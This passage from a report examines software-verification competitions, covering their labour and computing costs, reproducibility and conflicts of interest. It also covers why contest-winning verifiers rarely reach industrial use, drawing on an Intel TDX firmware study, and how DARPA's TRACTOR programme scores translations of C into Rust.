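Each competing team uploads its tool, describes it in a standard file, lists the categories it will enter and writes a short program that the organisers' software uses to start the tool and read its answers. A jury with a representative of each tool helps to settle disputes.

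The organisers don't publish how many hours they work. If each of the 19 people gave only three weeks a year, the total would be 57 weeks, or more than a year of full-time work.

A shortage of labour can also limit what a contest checks. *19th International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2024)* (Bobot, Bromberger and Jonáš, 2024) announced the end of SMT-COMP's experimental track for proofs, partly because turning it into a real competition would have meant an unmanageable amount of extra work for the organisers or the entrants. Organisers of other contests have similar problems. Markus Hecher told a seminar for organisers in October 2025 that the work of running the Model Counting Competition, in which solvers count a formula's solutions, had grown steadily as it added tracks and rankings (summarised in Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations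 in Automated Reasoning*).

### The computing bill

Beyer and Strejček report how much processor time SV-COMP 2026 used. One CPU-year is the work one processor does running nonstop for a year.

| Phase | Runs | CPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| Training: verifiers | 7.5 million | 53 |
| Training: validators | 95 million | 18 |
| Final: verifiers | 1.07 million | 9 |
| Final: validators | 24 million | 8 |
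| Total | About 128 million | 88 |

The training phase, in which teams test and repair their tools, used about four-fifths of the total. An organiser who budgeted only for the final runs would leave out most of what is needed.

Suppose that a cloud company charges $0.05 an hour for one processing unit with about 4 GB of memory. A year has about 8,766 hours, so the 88 CPU-years would cost:

88 × 8,766 × $0.05 ≈ $39,000

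This is probably too low, because SV-COMP reserves four processing units for each verifier and two for each validator, even if the tool uses only one. If every tool used one unit at a time, the 62 CPU-years for verifiers and 26 for validators would cost:

(62 × 4 + 26 × 2) × 8,766 × $0.05 ≈ $131,000

The true cost is probably between the two figures, plus storage. Even the higher figure is modest for a government, and the organisers' labour might well cost as much.

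SV-COMP avoids cloud prices by using a cluster of 168 machines at LMU Munich, Beyer's university. Each machine has eight processing units and 33 GB of memory, enough for two verifiers at once. During the final runs, a network switch failure made about a third of the cluster unavailable. If every tool used one processing unit at a time, the final runs would take about 14 days on the full cluster and 21 days on the remaining machines. The failure should not have affected the scores, since each tool still had the same time and memory, but a contest with a fixed announcement date needs spare time in its schedule for such failures.

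### StarExec and its successors

For many years, developers tested solvers on their own computers. *Towards StarExec in the Cloud* (Fuenmayor, McKeown and Sutcliffe, 2025) describes how a shared service called StarExec replaced this practice. The US National Science Foundation granted $2.11 million for StarExec in 2011, and it opened at the University of Iowa in 2012. The foundation granted another $1 million in 2017 for a smaller branch in Miami. Researchers could upload solvers and problems through a website and run them under the same limits. *StarExec* (Stump, Sutcliffe and Tinelli, 2014) reports that the service had 380 processors and 23 terabytes of disk space. StarExec eventually served 16 research communities and many of their annual contests.

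The Iowa site has since closed. Its maintainer had planned to run it normally for the 2024 and 2025 contests, then keep it readable for another year. The Miami branch is too small to replace it. Its grant covered the hardware and three years of administration, and Fuenmayor and colleagues say it now runs on a "shoe-string budget". They are rebuilding StarExec so that anyone can install it on a university cluster or in the cloud.

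The contests that relied on the Iowa site went different ways:

| Contest | New home |
|---|---|
| SMT-COMP, most tracks | LMU Munich since 2024 |
| SAT Competition, Main track | LMU Munich in 2025, Karlsruhe in 2026 |
| Termination Competition, for tools that prove that programs end | RWTH Aachen University since 2025 |

Bobot and colleagues chose LMU partly because an academic cluster seemed less likely to change its conditions at short notice. StarExec was academic too, although its users had time to prepare. The new machines had less memory, so the SMT-COMP organisers lowered the memory limit to 30 GB. They would also have had to restrict the size of proofs, which was another reason for ending the proof track.

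In 2025 the LMU cluster ran SV-COMP, most of SMT-COMP and the SAT Competition's Main track, so one long failure could have delayed all three. General-purpose university supercomputers are an alternative, but participants in the October 2025 seminar said these do not yet offer stable and repeatable conditions for testing solvers. In Karlsruhe, the SAT Competition planned to run only eight solvers at a time on each 76-core machine. The organisers give no reason, but programs sharing a machine can slow each other down by competing for memory. If that is why, reliable timing requires more than nine times as many cores as the solvers use.

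Running a contest on a commercial cloud still takes a lot of work. Amazon provides machines for the SAT Competition's Parallel and Cloud tracks, but the organisers skipped the Cloud track in 2025 because it was too demanding for Amazon's staff. Codel and colleagues report that the staff had spent an unsustainable amount of effort debugging poorly tested solvers. Entrants had to configure the machines by hand and could use up their credits if they left any running. For 2026, Amazon planned a single script to set up and shut down the machines, and a set of tests that every solver had to pass. The track returned that year, but with only one qualified entrant.

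### How organisers make runs repeatable

To repeat a run, an outsider needs the same tool, task, settings and limits. SV-COMP enforces the limits with BenchExec, a free program developed at LMU. BenchExec uses Linux control groups to count the time and memory used by a tool and every process it starts, so a tool can't exceed its limits by passing work to a second program. It uses Linux namespaces to separate each run from others on the same machine. A companion program, BenchCloud, distributes the runs over the cluster.

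An episode at the Termination Competition shows why such measurements matter. In June 2024, Frohn (2024), the contest's organiser, told entrants that BenchExec was no longer available on StarExec and that an older program would replace it. An entrant objected that the older program had handled memory badly, especially for tools written in Java. In 2019, the developers of one such tool, AProVE, had blamed its loss of first place on runs that ran out of memory. Frohn considered removing the memory limit and running one task per machine, which would have doubled the contest's length. BenchExec was working again after about a week.

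SV-COMP teams upload their tools to Zenodo, a public archive for research data that keeps each version permanently. The organisers also archive the tasks, the witnesses and their own software there. Beyer and Strejček's *Results of the 15th Intl. Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP 2026)* contains 29.5 GB of tables, logs and scores, and *Verification Witnesses from Verification Tools (SV-COMP 2026)* contains 15.8 GB of witnesses. Each witness file has a fingerprint computed from its contents as its name, so users can tell if the file has changed. The first version of the results archive lacked some data tables, which the organisers added in April 2026.

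SV-COMP requires each tool to have a licence that lets anyone evaluate it and publish the results, so that outsiders can use the archived copy. The licences for the tasks must allow commercial use so that developers of commercial verifiers can take part. According to SV-COMP, a tool must also pass automatic tests that check whether it starts in the competition's environment to qualify.

### Rerunning old entries

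Older contests left much less complete records. *SAT Heritage* (Audemard, Paulevé and Simon, 2020) counts 1,058 entries up to 2019 in SAT contests and an early collection, with some entries counted more than once. For five events with 151 entries in total, its inventory lists neither source code nor compiled programs. For the contests from 2002 to 2005, it lists only compiled programs, which users can run but can't easily study or repair.

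Source code isn't always enough to run an old solver, because it may need compilers and libraries that modern systems no longer include. Audemard and colleagues packaged solvers in containers, which are files that hold a program and the system software it needs. For solvers from 2000, they used a version of Linux from that time. A user can now run an archived solver with one command, but still needs the right settings. For example, SAT Competition solvers have had to write proofs since 2016, so anyone measuring their speed without proofs must find out how to turn off proof writing in each solver.

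No published study seems to have rerun a whole past contest, with its original entries, tasks and limits, to see whether the ranking stays the same. The closest work, such as *The SAT Museum*, reran only selected solvers.

SV-COMP reruns old tools. In 2026 it included 29 verifiers that no team supported any more. This suggests that many archived tools still run, but it doesn't test whether their old results can be reproduced, because the tasks had changed. Some of these verifiers could produce correctness witnesses only in an abandoned format, so the organisers made an exception and checked those witnesses with the previous year's versions of the validators.

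*The Model Counting Competitions 2021-2023* (2025) reports that the organisers had to run some solvers several times because disk space was short. The published archive may contain several of these runs, so a user has to work out which run counted.

### What an archive cannot preserve

Running times vary, and a small change matters most near the time limit. Suppose that a SAT solver takes 4,950 seconds on a formula, just under the limit of 5,000. On a machine that is 2% slower, it would need 5,049 seconds and fail. Under the SAT Competition's rules, its charge for that formula would rise from 4,950 to 10,000 seconds. Averaged over 400 formulas, its score would get worse by:

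(10,000 − 4,950) / 400 ≈ 12.6 seconds

Five such failures would add 63 seconds, more than the 55 seconds that separated second place from third in the 2025 Main track. An outsider who repeated the contest could therefore get a different ranking even if no one made a mistake.

Changing the hardware can have a larger effect, because solvers do not all speed up equally, as MapleSat19's results on old and new computers showed. Once a cluster is gone, nobody can repeat its timings exactly.

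Results are harder to reproduce if an entrant calls a language model over the internet. The organisers can archive the program that queries the model, but not a model that stays on a company's servers. The company may change or withdraw the model, and even an unchanged model may answer the same question differently. Organisers could require a model that they can download and archive. AI-written SAT solvers are easier to preserve if they run without the model that wrote them.

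If a remote model's proof is stored as a certificate, anyone can check it years later without the model. The check would confirm that the answer was correct, but it wouldn't show how long the model took or how often it would succeed again. A contest that ranks entrants by proved results therefore depends less on old hardware and remote models than one that ranks them by speed.

### Organisers who also compete

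Thirteen of the 19 people on SV-COMP's 2026 committee also represented at least one verifier or validator in the contest. The overall winner, UAutomizer, and the runner-up, CPAchecker, both had representatives on the committee. CPAchecker's representative works at LMU, as does Beyer, one of the two chairs. Third-placed Symbiotic comes from Masaryk University, where the other chair, Jan Strejček, works.

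None of this shows that anyone cheated. The tasks are public, entrants see the results before publication and can object, and outsiders can inspect the logs. The scoring rules did not simply favour the chairs' universities either. CPAchecker solved 21,632 tasks and UAutomizer 16,550, but UAutomizer won because of how the rules weight different answers and categories.

Openness offers less protection where organisers must use judgement. SV-COMP requires each tool to differ from the others in concept or implementation. Since 2026, seven committee members have checked whether tools qualify. Six of them represent tools of their own, so they may have to decide whether a rival is original enough to enter. The earlier arrangement had a similar weakness, because the jury of tool representatives made these decisions.

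Other contests have different safeguards. CHC-COMP (2026), a contest for solvers that handle a type of formula used in program verification, announced that its organisers had contributed to two entrants, Golem and Theta. They saw no conflict of interest because every solver would run on all the available problems. This prevents them from choosing problems that suit their own solvers, but they still set the rules and limits. Bobot and colleagues named the solvers each of them had worked on and excluded organisers with ties to an entrant from decisions about faulty problems and unclear rules. Their rule covers more of the decisions that matter, provided enough organisers without such ties remain.

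That can be difficult in a small field. Martin Jonáš, for example, helped organise SMT-COMP in 2024 and 2026, has worked on two SMT solvers and represents Symbiotic in SV-COMP. A government could pay an evaluator that doesn't compete, as DARPA does for TRACTOR, but the evaluator would still need staff who understand the tools well and have no stake in any of them.

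## Why do contest-winning verifiers rarely become industrial tools?

Many products, from chip-design software to the package manager Conda, use SAT and SMT solvers that their users never see, but few ordinary programmers use the verifiers that win SV-COMP. A solver needs only a formula, which the product can generate, whereas a verifier needs a property to check, a model of everything the program interacts with, and a parser that can read the code. SV-COMP's organisers supply the property and the model with every task.

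Nobody publishes usage figures for these verifiers, so the gap between contest success and industrial use is hard to measure. There is good evidence for firmware, the software that runs closest to the hardware. *A Case Study in Firmware Verification* (Beyer, Chien et al., 2026) reports that companies still check firmware mainly by reading and testing the code, although it is mostly written in C and many verifiers for C exist. The general pattern also has important exceptions.

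### Tools that companies do use

Amazon's cloud customers write rules about who may access their data. *A Billion SMT Queries a Day* (Rungta, 2022) explains how Amazon turns questions about these rules into formulas. For example, to find out whether a stranger could read a file, an SMT solver looks for a request from outside the company that the rules allow. If none exists, the file is private. Customers don't need to know that a solver is involved.

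Amazon also uses the C verifier CBMC. *Code-level model checking in the software development workflow at Amazon Web Services* (Chong, Cook and colleagues, 2021) describes four years of this work on boot loaders, encryption code and other low-level programs. Amazon's programmers increasingly wrote the specifications themselves.

Meta uses Infer, which looks for likely bugs such as memory errors. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) reports that programmers fixed almost none of the problems when Infer delivered them as a list after an overnight run, but fixed more than 70% when the same analysis delivered its warnings as comments during code review.

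Dartagnan checks concurrent programs, taking into account that processors may reorder memory operations. Its 2026 SV-COMP entry came from the Technical University of Braunschweig and Huawei's research centre in Dresden, according to the *Replication package for the Dartagnan tool for SVCOMP 2026* (2025). Paolillo, Ponce de León and colleagues used Dartagnan in *Verifying and Optimizing Compact NUMA-Aware Locks on Weak Memory Models* (2021) and found that an important Linux lock was incorrect under the Linux kernel's own memory rules but correct on two common types of processor.

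These three verifiers had very different results in the contest:

| Tool | Result in SV-COMP 2026 |
|---|---|
| CBMC | −1,690 of a possible 7,140 points in C.SoftwareSystems, the group of tasks from real software |
| Infer | −28,819 points in the same group |
| Dartagnan | Second place for concurrent programs, after winning in 2024 |

The scores for CBMC and Infer in SV-COMP (2026) are weak evidence of how useful the tools are. No team supported either entry, and Infer is meant to help programmers find bugs, not to decide whether a program satisfies a given property. Still, a company that chose tools by contest score would have rejected both.

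### What a contest task leaves out

Intel's TDX Module shows how much work it takes to turn real code into a contest task. This firmware protects virtual machines in a data centre from other software on the same computer. Outside software can call 108 of its functions, and an attacker could call any of them with harmful inputs.

Beyer and colleagues, one of whom works at Intel, prepared 22 of these functions for verification. For each task, they wrote a harness, a small program that sets up the situation to be checked. A much simplified harness might look like this:

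```c
struct page p;
fill_with_any_values(&p);
assume(p.state != READY);
int result = configure_key(&p);
assert(result == WRONG_STATE);
```

The first two lines create a memory page with unknown contents. The third restricts the check to pages that are not ready. The harness then calls Intel's function and checks that it returns the correct error code. A verifier must prove this for every page that is not ready.

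Someone has to find such requirements in Intel's documentation, which is written for people. Where it was ambiguous or incomplete, the researchers used their best interpretation. They also had to replace instructions that only the hardware can carry out. At first they let each replacement return any value, and they planned to make one more precise only if it caused a false alarm. Most of the first versions were good enough.

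The project took 10 to 12 person-months and produced 418 tasks. The tasks check, for example, that functions reject invalid inputs and leave certain registers unchanged. The researchers left out properties about the flow of secret information because tools for checking them are less mature, even though keeping data secret is a main purpose of TDX.

### Contest winners on real firmware

Beyer and colleagues gave six tools up to an hour of processor time per task, four times SV-COMP's limit. Together, the tools solved 245 of the 418 tasks, or 59%. KLEE, which explores a program's possible paths, solved 237, and CBMC solved 117. Three of SV-COMP 2025's top-ranking tools solved none: the overall winner, UAutomizer, and the first- and second-place tools for real software, CPAchecker and Mopsa.

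UAutomizer could not read the programs because it did not fully support unnamed unions inside other structures. Firmware often uses unions, which let C code treat the same piece of memory in several ways, for example as a single 64-bit number and as a set of smaller fields. CPAchecker failed to read 141 tasks for a similar reason and crashed or ran out of time on the others. Mopsa read all the tasks but produced no verdicts.

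A verifier that misinterprets a program can be worse than one that fails to process it. C compilers normally leave a gap after a one-byte value so that a four-byte number can start at a convenient address. Firmware programmers can tell the compiler to leave no gaps, because the hardware expects the data in exact positions. CBMC, CPAchecker and UAutomizer did not handle these instructions correctly, so they could analyse the wrong bytes without warning.

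The way a harness fills memory also greatly affected how many tasks tools solved. A general-purpose harness can set each byte in a loop, but for a 4,096-byte page the verifier must then work through 4,096 iterations before it reaches Intel's code. CBMC, KLEE and ESBMC have built-in commands that fill the memory in one step. Tools solved 245 tasks with such commands, 41 with the byte-by-byte loop and 2 with a version that filled each field separately.

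When a function rejects a bad input immediately, most of its code is irrelevant to the check. Removing that code is also a promising shortcut. It let one task finish in seconds that no tool could previously solve in an hour.

### Industrial tasks inside SV-COMP

SV-COMP's organisers want to speed up the transfer of verifiers to industry and have added tasks from real software to the contest. Beyer and colleagues contributed their firmware tasks, and the TDX category grew from 146 tasks in 2025 to 836 in 2026. The table compares the TDX category with three other sources and leaves out unsupported tools and those that only combine others.

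| Source of the tasks | Tasks | Maximum score | Best verifier | UAutomizer, the overall winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux drivers, unreachability | 2,318 | 4,440 | Mopsa, 3,456 | 2,731 |
| Amazon's C library, unreachability | 349 | 536 | Symbiotic, 260 | 120 |
| Basic Unix commands, memory safety | 163 | 231 | Mopsa, 26 | 0 |
| Intel TDX Module, unreachability | 836 | 1,014 | CPAchecker, 71 | 0 |

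UAutomizer has won the overall ranking four years in a row, according to Ultimate, the project that develops it. In 2026 it earned 52% of all available points but only 10% of the points for real software, so the overall winner is not necessarily the best choice for a company.

The verifiers did best on Linux drivers, which have been in the contest since its early years, and worst on TDX, which arrived in 2025. The difference may partly be because developers have had more time to practice on the drivers. Also, not all tools yet supported the new standard command for filling memory that the 2026 tasks use, which SV-COMP adopted because of the firmware study. CBMC scored nothing on these tasks, although a newer version using its own command had solved 117 in the study. Beyer and Strejček plan to encourage support for the new command by adding more tasks that use it.

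Huawei tried a different approach. It contributed some difficult concurrent programs to a demonstration category of 66 tasks and offered prizes of €3,000, €1,500 and €500 to the top three teams without Huawei employees. Witnesses did not affect the score. Dartagnan did best, with 71 of 123 points, but was ineligible for a prize. The prizes went to Goblint with 34 points, CPAchecker with 3 and UGemCutter with 1. Deagle, which had won the main concurrency group, scored −11.

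Two of the three prizes thus went to tools that had almost no success on Huawei's problems. A minimum score would have prevented this. One round is too little to judge whether prizes work, since developers may improve their tools for the next round. But €5,000 pays for perhaps a few weeks of a programmer's time, much less time than the TDX researchers needed to prepare their tasks.

### Deadlines, false alarms and maintenance

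SV-COMP's limit of 15 minutes per task doesn't match a normal working situation. If each of the 418 firmware tasks took the full hour the researchers allowed, one tool would need 418 hours of processor time, or just over four hours on 100 processors. That is fast enough for an overnight check but too slow for a programmer waiting for a code review. Meta's experience with Infer suggests that the timing of a warning can matter as much as its accuracy.

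Winning verifiers raise few false alarms in the contest, but a company would probably see more because its model of the environment is imperfect. If the model lets a sensor return any number, a verifier may report a crash at a temperature of −5,000 degrees, and someone then has to investigate the report and correct the model. Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 programmers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* All 20 thought such tools were useful, but false alarms and poorly presented warnings put them off.

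Companies also need tools that someone will still maintain in ten years, and many of the verifiers in SV-COMP no longer have an active team. One of them, VeriAbsL, scored 14,404 points in C.ReachSafety in 2026, more than the official winner's 12,866. SV-COMP (2024) lists VeriAbsL as that year's winner of the same group. Some tools without an active team are still developed, such as CBMC, which has newer versions. But researchers usually advance their careers by publishing new ideas, and supporting another compiler feature rarely makes a good paper.

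Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) found similar obstacles when they surveyed 216 professionals for *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*. Many wanted to use formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind verifiers and proof assistants, but considered them hard to use. Scalability, skills and education were among the main challenges.

Specialists are more enthusiastic about formal methods. In *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020), about 62% of 130 prominent experts thought it was probably or definitely impossible to design trustworthy systems without them. These experts had built their careers on the subject, so their answers are weak evidence of what companies believe. Garavel and colleagues also cite a survey of 31 people in aerospace, which found that the main barriers were education, software tools and the industrial environment.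 They warn that many universities are cutting their courses on formal methods and that companies are moving specialists to other work, especially AI.

### What verified systems have cost

Some projects have delivered verified systems without a contest-winning tool. The best known is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system) that researchers in Australia proved correct with the proof assistant Isabelle. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports that the proof covered 8,700 lines of C and took about 20 person-years, with 11 spent on the proof itself and nine on reusable tools and libraries. The researchers estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years.

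| Basis | Person-years | Lines of C verified per person-year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole seL4 proof effort | 20 | 435 |
| Without reusable tools and libraries | 11 | 791 |
| Estimate for a similar new kernel | 6 | 1,450 |

Even at the best of these rates, a million-line program would take almost 700 person-years. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012, therefore concentrated on the most critical parts. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the results. On an unmanned Boeing helicopter, seL4 separated the systems needed for flight from less trustworthy software. Professional attackers who were given control of an unverified part could not use it to disrupt the flight.

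The seL4 proof shows that the code does everything its specification requires. The TDX tasks cover only selected properties, so their cost per function can't be compared with seL4's. The security reviews that companies already pay for are a closer comparison. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's review of the main changes since the module's first version. According to Lee's *A Case Study in Firmware Verification on Intel TDX Module* (2026), that review took five researchers six months, or up to 30 person-months.

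The verification study took less than half of that but covered only a fifth of the functions, and its tools left 41% of the tasks unsolved. Its one lasting advantage is that Intel can rerun the same checks whenever the code changes. Human reviewers, though, can notice dangers that nobody thought to specify, so a company that could afford both methods would have good reason to use them.

### Will AI make verification cheaper?

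AI has probably already made proofs take much less work, as Li and Wang's benchmark and the verification of the xv6 operating system suggest. Most of the work on seL4 went into proofs and proof tools, so a similar project today might need far fewer people.

Making proofs easier to produce would have saved little work on the TDX Module, because the verifiers already searched for proofs automatically. People spent their time writing harnesses, modelling hardware and interpreting Intel's documentation. AI could help with these tasks too, but mistakes in them are harder to detect. A proof checker's kernel rejects a faulty proof, whereas a faulty assumption in a harness may exclude the dangerous inputs. If the harness above assumed that `p.state` was both ready and not ready, every later assertion would hold.

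To look for such mistakes, the TDX researchers placed markers at several points in each task and had the tools search for a run that reached them. If the assumptions contradict each other, no run can reach a marker placed after them. But the tools could not reach about 30% of the markers at the start of Intel's functions, because the assumptions involved long loops that the tools handled badly. Someone still had to work out whether the harness or the tool was at fault.

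AI may remove some of the other obstacles sooner. Making a verifier parse unnamed unions is ordinary programming with clear tests for success, and coding agents are good at such work. They could also update harnesses when the code changes, which would reduce maintenance work.

The direct evidence comes mainly from benchmarks and research projects. No company appears to have published the full cost of verifying a commercial product with AI alongside the cost of its earlier methods. The full cost includes specifications, false alarms and later changes, so an estimate based on the price of proofs alone will probably be too low.

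## How does DARPA score the translation of C into Rust?

DARPA's TRACTOR programme uses the original C program as the standard for its Rust translation. Teams therefore don't have to write down what the program should do, which is part of what makes verification laborious. MIT Lincoln Laboratory runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the results. It also measures how much unsafe Rust a translation contains, how well it performs and how closely it resembles a skilled programmer's code. These measures can favour different translations, and in the laboratory's benchmark report, Okhravi and colleagues give no formula for combining them.

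### Teams, tests and the missing competitions

Wallach says the six teams' approaches range from machine learning to programming-language theory. Intel takes part, and Barrett-Wilt reports that the Wisconsin–Madison team includes researchers from Berkeley, Edinburgh and Illinois. *Military researchers ask industry for ways of translating legacy software automatically* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2024) reports that DARPA also asked for theoretical work on multithreaded programs. Even defining when two versions of such a program are equivalent is a research problem, and neither of the laboratory's first two test batteries includes multithreaded programs.

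A battery is a set of fairly small C programs. The laboratory also sets milestone projects, which are closer to real software. By September 2026 it had released two batteries and three projects:

| Release | Contents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Battery 01 | 150 programs | Arrays, simple data structures and global variables, but no memory that the program requests while running |
| Project 00 | A library that generates natural-looking random patterns | Floating-point arithmetic and fast loops |
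| Project 01 | SPHINCS+, a library for digital signatures | Operations on single bits, and several versions built from the same code |
| Battery 02 | 80 programs of 150 to 3,000 lines | Requesting and releasing memory, several pointers to the same data, and access to files |
| Project 02 | A modified version of libgit2, with about 100,000 lines | All the features of Battery 02 at once |

Battery 02 is harder because safe Rust restricts how the parts of a program share data. At any moment, either one part may change a piece of data or several parts may read it, but not both. C has no such rule, and many C programs can change the same data through several pointers. A translator often has to reorganise such a program instead of converting it line by line. The battery also includes a few entries from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants deliberately made their code's behaviour hard to see.

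The teams receive the public test programs six months before an evaluation. If a tool does much better on the public programs than on the hidden ones, its developers have probably tuned it to the public ones. An AI model may still have been trained on code similar to the hidden programs, because the laboratory adapted some of its tests from open-source code.

In 2024 DARPA promised public competitions, but they do not appear to have taken place. The programme's web page, DARPA's *TRACTOR*, lists the laboratory's evaluation and its published tests and tools, but no competition.

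Farrukh, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, used the published tests to evaluate their translator on 13 of the 15 programs in Battery 01 that the six teams had failed most often. They could see how many teams had translated each program correctly, but not which teams, because the laboratory had published only combined results. SV-COMP, by contrast, publishes every tool's result on every task.

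### Matching the C program

The laboratory tests a translation with test vectors, each of which contains an input and the expected result. Wallach's 2026 keynote included this C program, which greets the user:

```c
int main(int argc, char **argv) {
  printf("Hello, %s\n", argv[1]);
}
```

Here `argv[1]` is the first word that the user types after the program's name. A simplified test vector could look like this:

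```json
{
  "argv": ["Ada"],
  "stdout": "Hello, Ada\n",
  "stderr": "",
  "rc": 0
}
```

The program must print the greeting, print no error message and return code 0, which means success. A translation has to match all its vectors. The laboratory can specify a pattern instead of exact text, for example to allow small differences between floating-point numbers.

Two programs check the code. Cando runs a single vector and compares the results. Test Runner builds the C or Rust code, runs each vector in a separate container and checks which files the program created, changed or deleted. The laboratory also runs the vectors on the original C code to confirm the expected results.

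Translators receive the C code and its build instructions, but not the vectors. Farrukh and colleagues followed this rule and wrote their own tests for their translator to use during translation. In one experiment on Battery 02, Arvinte and Cornelius gave Intel's tool expert-written tests as feedback, so its scores there may be higher than in an official evaluation.

If users run a program directly, only its outward behaviour matters, and the translator may reorganise everything inside. The rules are stricter for libraries, which other programs call. A translated library must keep the names and forms of the original C functions, because the laboratory calls both versions in the same way. This makes translation harder, but a company can then replace its old C libraries with Rust ones one at a time, without changing the programs that use them.

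A small difference in numerical precision can make a library fail. In one program that Farrukh and colleagues tried, the C code converts a number to double precision, about 16 significant digits, before raising it to a power. The translator used a Rust function that works in single precision, about seven digits, and the translation matched only 62.5% of the vectors.

This empirical notion of correctness covers only the inputs tested. If "Ada" were the only test, a Rust program that always printed "Hello, Ada" would pass. According to Arvinte and Cornelius, some programs in Battery 02 do have only one test. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) reports that the developers' own checks for eleven published translators had accepted 86 faulty translations. In 81 of these cases, the check had never compared the programs on an input that exposed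 the fault.

### A greeting without a name

If the user types no name, `argv[1]` is a null pointer, and the C standard does not define what `printf` does with it. According to Wallach's slide, the program will crash, but on most Linux systems the C library would normally print "Hello, (null)" instead.

Wallach compared two Rust versions. The first came from C2Rust, a tool that converts C mechanically. It calls the same `printf` function with the same pointer, so it behaves just like the C program. The second, slightly edited here, is what a Rust programmer might write:

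```rust
fn main() {
    let name = std::env::args().nth(1)
        .unwrap_or(String::new());
    println!("Hello, {}", name);
}
```

If there is no name, this version uses an empty one and prints "Hello, " with nothing after it.

The laboratory judges both versions against the compiled C program, not the C standard. DARPA had told applicants in 2024 that "C" meant C as compiled by clang, a widely used compiler. If the C program reliably prints "Hello, (null)" on the test computer, a correct translation must print it too. By this rule, the C2Rust version is correct and the hand-written one is not.

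In practice, this input would not affect the automatic score. The laboratory marks vectors that it knows cause undefined behaviour, and Cando skips them. Evaluators separately and informally review how translations handle such cases.

| | C2Rust version | Hand-written version |
|---|---|---|
| Output for "Ada" | Hello, Ada | Hello, Ada |
| Behaviour without a name | The same as the C program | Prints an empty name |
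| Correct without a name, if the compiled program is the standard | Yes | No |
| Effect of this case on the automatic score | None | None |
| Operations that need unsafe Rust | 4 | 0 |
| Resembles a skilled programmer's code | No | Yes |

Okhravi and colleagues think the worst way to handle undefined behaviour is to silently change what the program does. Keeping the C program's behaviour is better because the two programs then match, although the translation gains less safety. A third option is to stop with an error, using either an explicit check or the checks built into safe Rust. They acknowledge that the best choice is unclear.

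By this standard, the hand-written greeting program belongs in the worst group, although Wallach presented it as an example of good translation. Substituting an empty name is harmless in a greeting, but it could be dangerous in a program that deletes the folder `/home/` followed by the user's name. If the name is missing, the C version might crash or look for a folder called "(null)", while a version that substitutes an empty name could delete every user's files.

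Even safe Rust does not always report such errors. The function from the introduction that strips a minus sign fails for the smallest 32-bit integer. In debug mode, which is meant for testing, a straightforward Rust translation stops with an error. In release mode, Rust leaves out this check by default, and the function returns the same negative number as the C version usually does.

Leaving undefined behaviour out of the automatic score avoids penalising a translator for fixing a bug. However, buffer overflows and many other attacks rely on undefined behaviour, so the score provides little information about how a translation responds to them. If the translation contains only safe Rust, the compiler's guarantee of memory safety provides much of the missing assurance. The guarantee does not cover unsafe Rust, so the laboratory measures unsafe code separately.

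### Counting unsafe operations

The laboratory measures unsafe Rust with a modified Rust compiler that counts the operations that must be marked unsafe. Counting the lines marked unsafe would be simplest, but it can mislead because a marked block may contain mostly ordinary code. The counted operations include calling an unsafe function, using a global variable that the program can change, and reading memory through a raw pointer, which Rust does not check. C2Rust's greeting program has four such operations: three calls to unsafe functions and one use of a raw pointer.

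Translated libraries can't avoid such operations entirely. C code passes a list of numbers as an address and a length, and Rust has no way to check that the address really leads to that many numbers. A careful translation limits the risk to a thin wrapper:

```rust
fn total(values: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    values.iter().sum()
}

pub unsafe extern "C" fn sum(p: *const i32, n: usize) -> i32 {
    total(std::slice::from_raw_parts(p, n))
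}
```

The wrapper, `sum`, has the form C programs expect. It performs one unsafe operation, turning the address and length into a Rust list, and passes the list to the safe function `total`. A caller that gives the wrong length can still cause an error, but a reviewer has only one line to check.

In at least one translation, Okhravi and colleagues found a safe function that the program never used. The unsafe wrapper did the whole job again by itself. For the example above, such a wrapper could look like this:

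```rust
pub unsafe extern "C" fn sum(p: *const i32, n: usize) -> i32 {
    let mut s = 0;
    for i in 0..n { s += *p.add(i); }
    s
}
```

This version has two unsafe operations instead of one, so the count barely reveals the problem. The tests miss it too because they call only the wrapper, so the safe function could be completely wrong without affecting the result. The Rust compiler normally warns about unused functions, but not if they are public or if someone has turned the warning off. Okhravi and colleagues do not say whether the team did this on purpose. They concluded that software cannot reliably distinguish a thin wrapper from one that does the real work, so the laboratory describes the unsafe code in words as well as counting it.

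Intel's tool makes this kind of duplication easier to spot by writing the wrappers for C separately from the translated modules. It starts every translated module with a line that makes the compiler reject any unsafe code.

A lower count of unsafe operations can also hide a danger. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (Tadesse, Nitin and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that checks whether a file name is "." or "..". C2Rust's version was marked as unsafe and contained six unsafe operations by the laboratory's definition. C2SaferRust, which uses a language model to improve C2Rust's output, reduced them to one and removed the mark. But the function still doesn't check that the pointer it receives is valid, and safe code can now pass it an invalid one without a compiler error.

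### What counts as idiomatic

The laboratory uses three automatic measures of how idiomatic a translation is:

- Errors and warnings from the Rust compiler, for example about unused variables.
- Warnings from Clippy, Rust's standard style checker. The laboratory uses five groups of Clippy's rules, which cover mistakes, suspicious code, needless complexity, slow code and style.
- The average complexity of the functions in the C and Rust versions. A function scores 1 if it has no branches or loops, and each branch or loop adds 1.

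People then read the code and mark it from 1 to 5 in six areas:

| Area | Signs of a low mark | Signs of a high mark |
|---|---|---|
| Project structure | Everything in one file, with few or no tests | Other projects could use it as a template |
| Ownership and data flow | Repeated copying just to satisfy the compiler | A design that shares little data |
| Error handling and unsafe code | Ordinary errors stop the program, and nobody has explained the unsafe code | Clear types of error, and no unsafe code or a full justification for it |
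| Types and abstractions | Plain numbers or text where only a few values make sense | The compiler rejects incorrect use |
| Expressions and control flow | C-style loops that count through positions in a list | A deliberate choice between loops and Rust's tools for processing lists |
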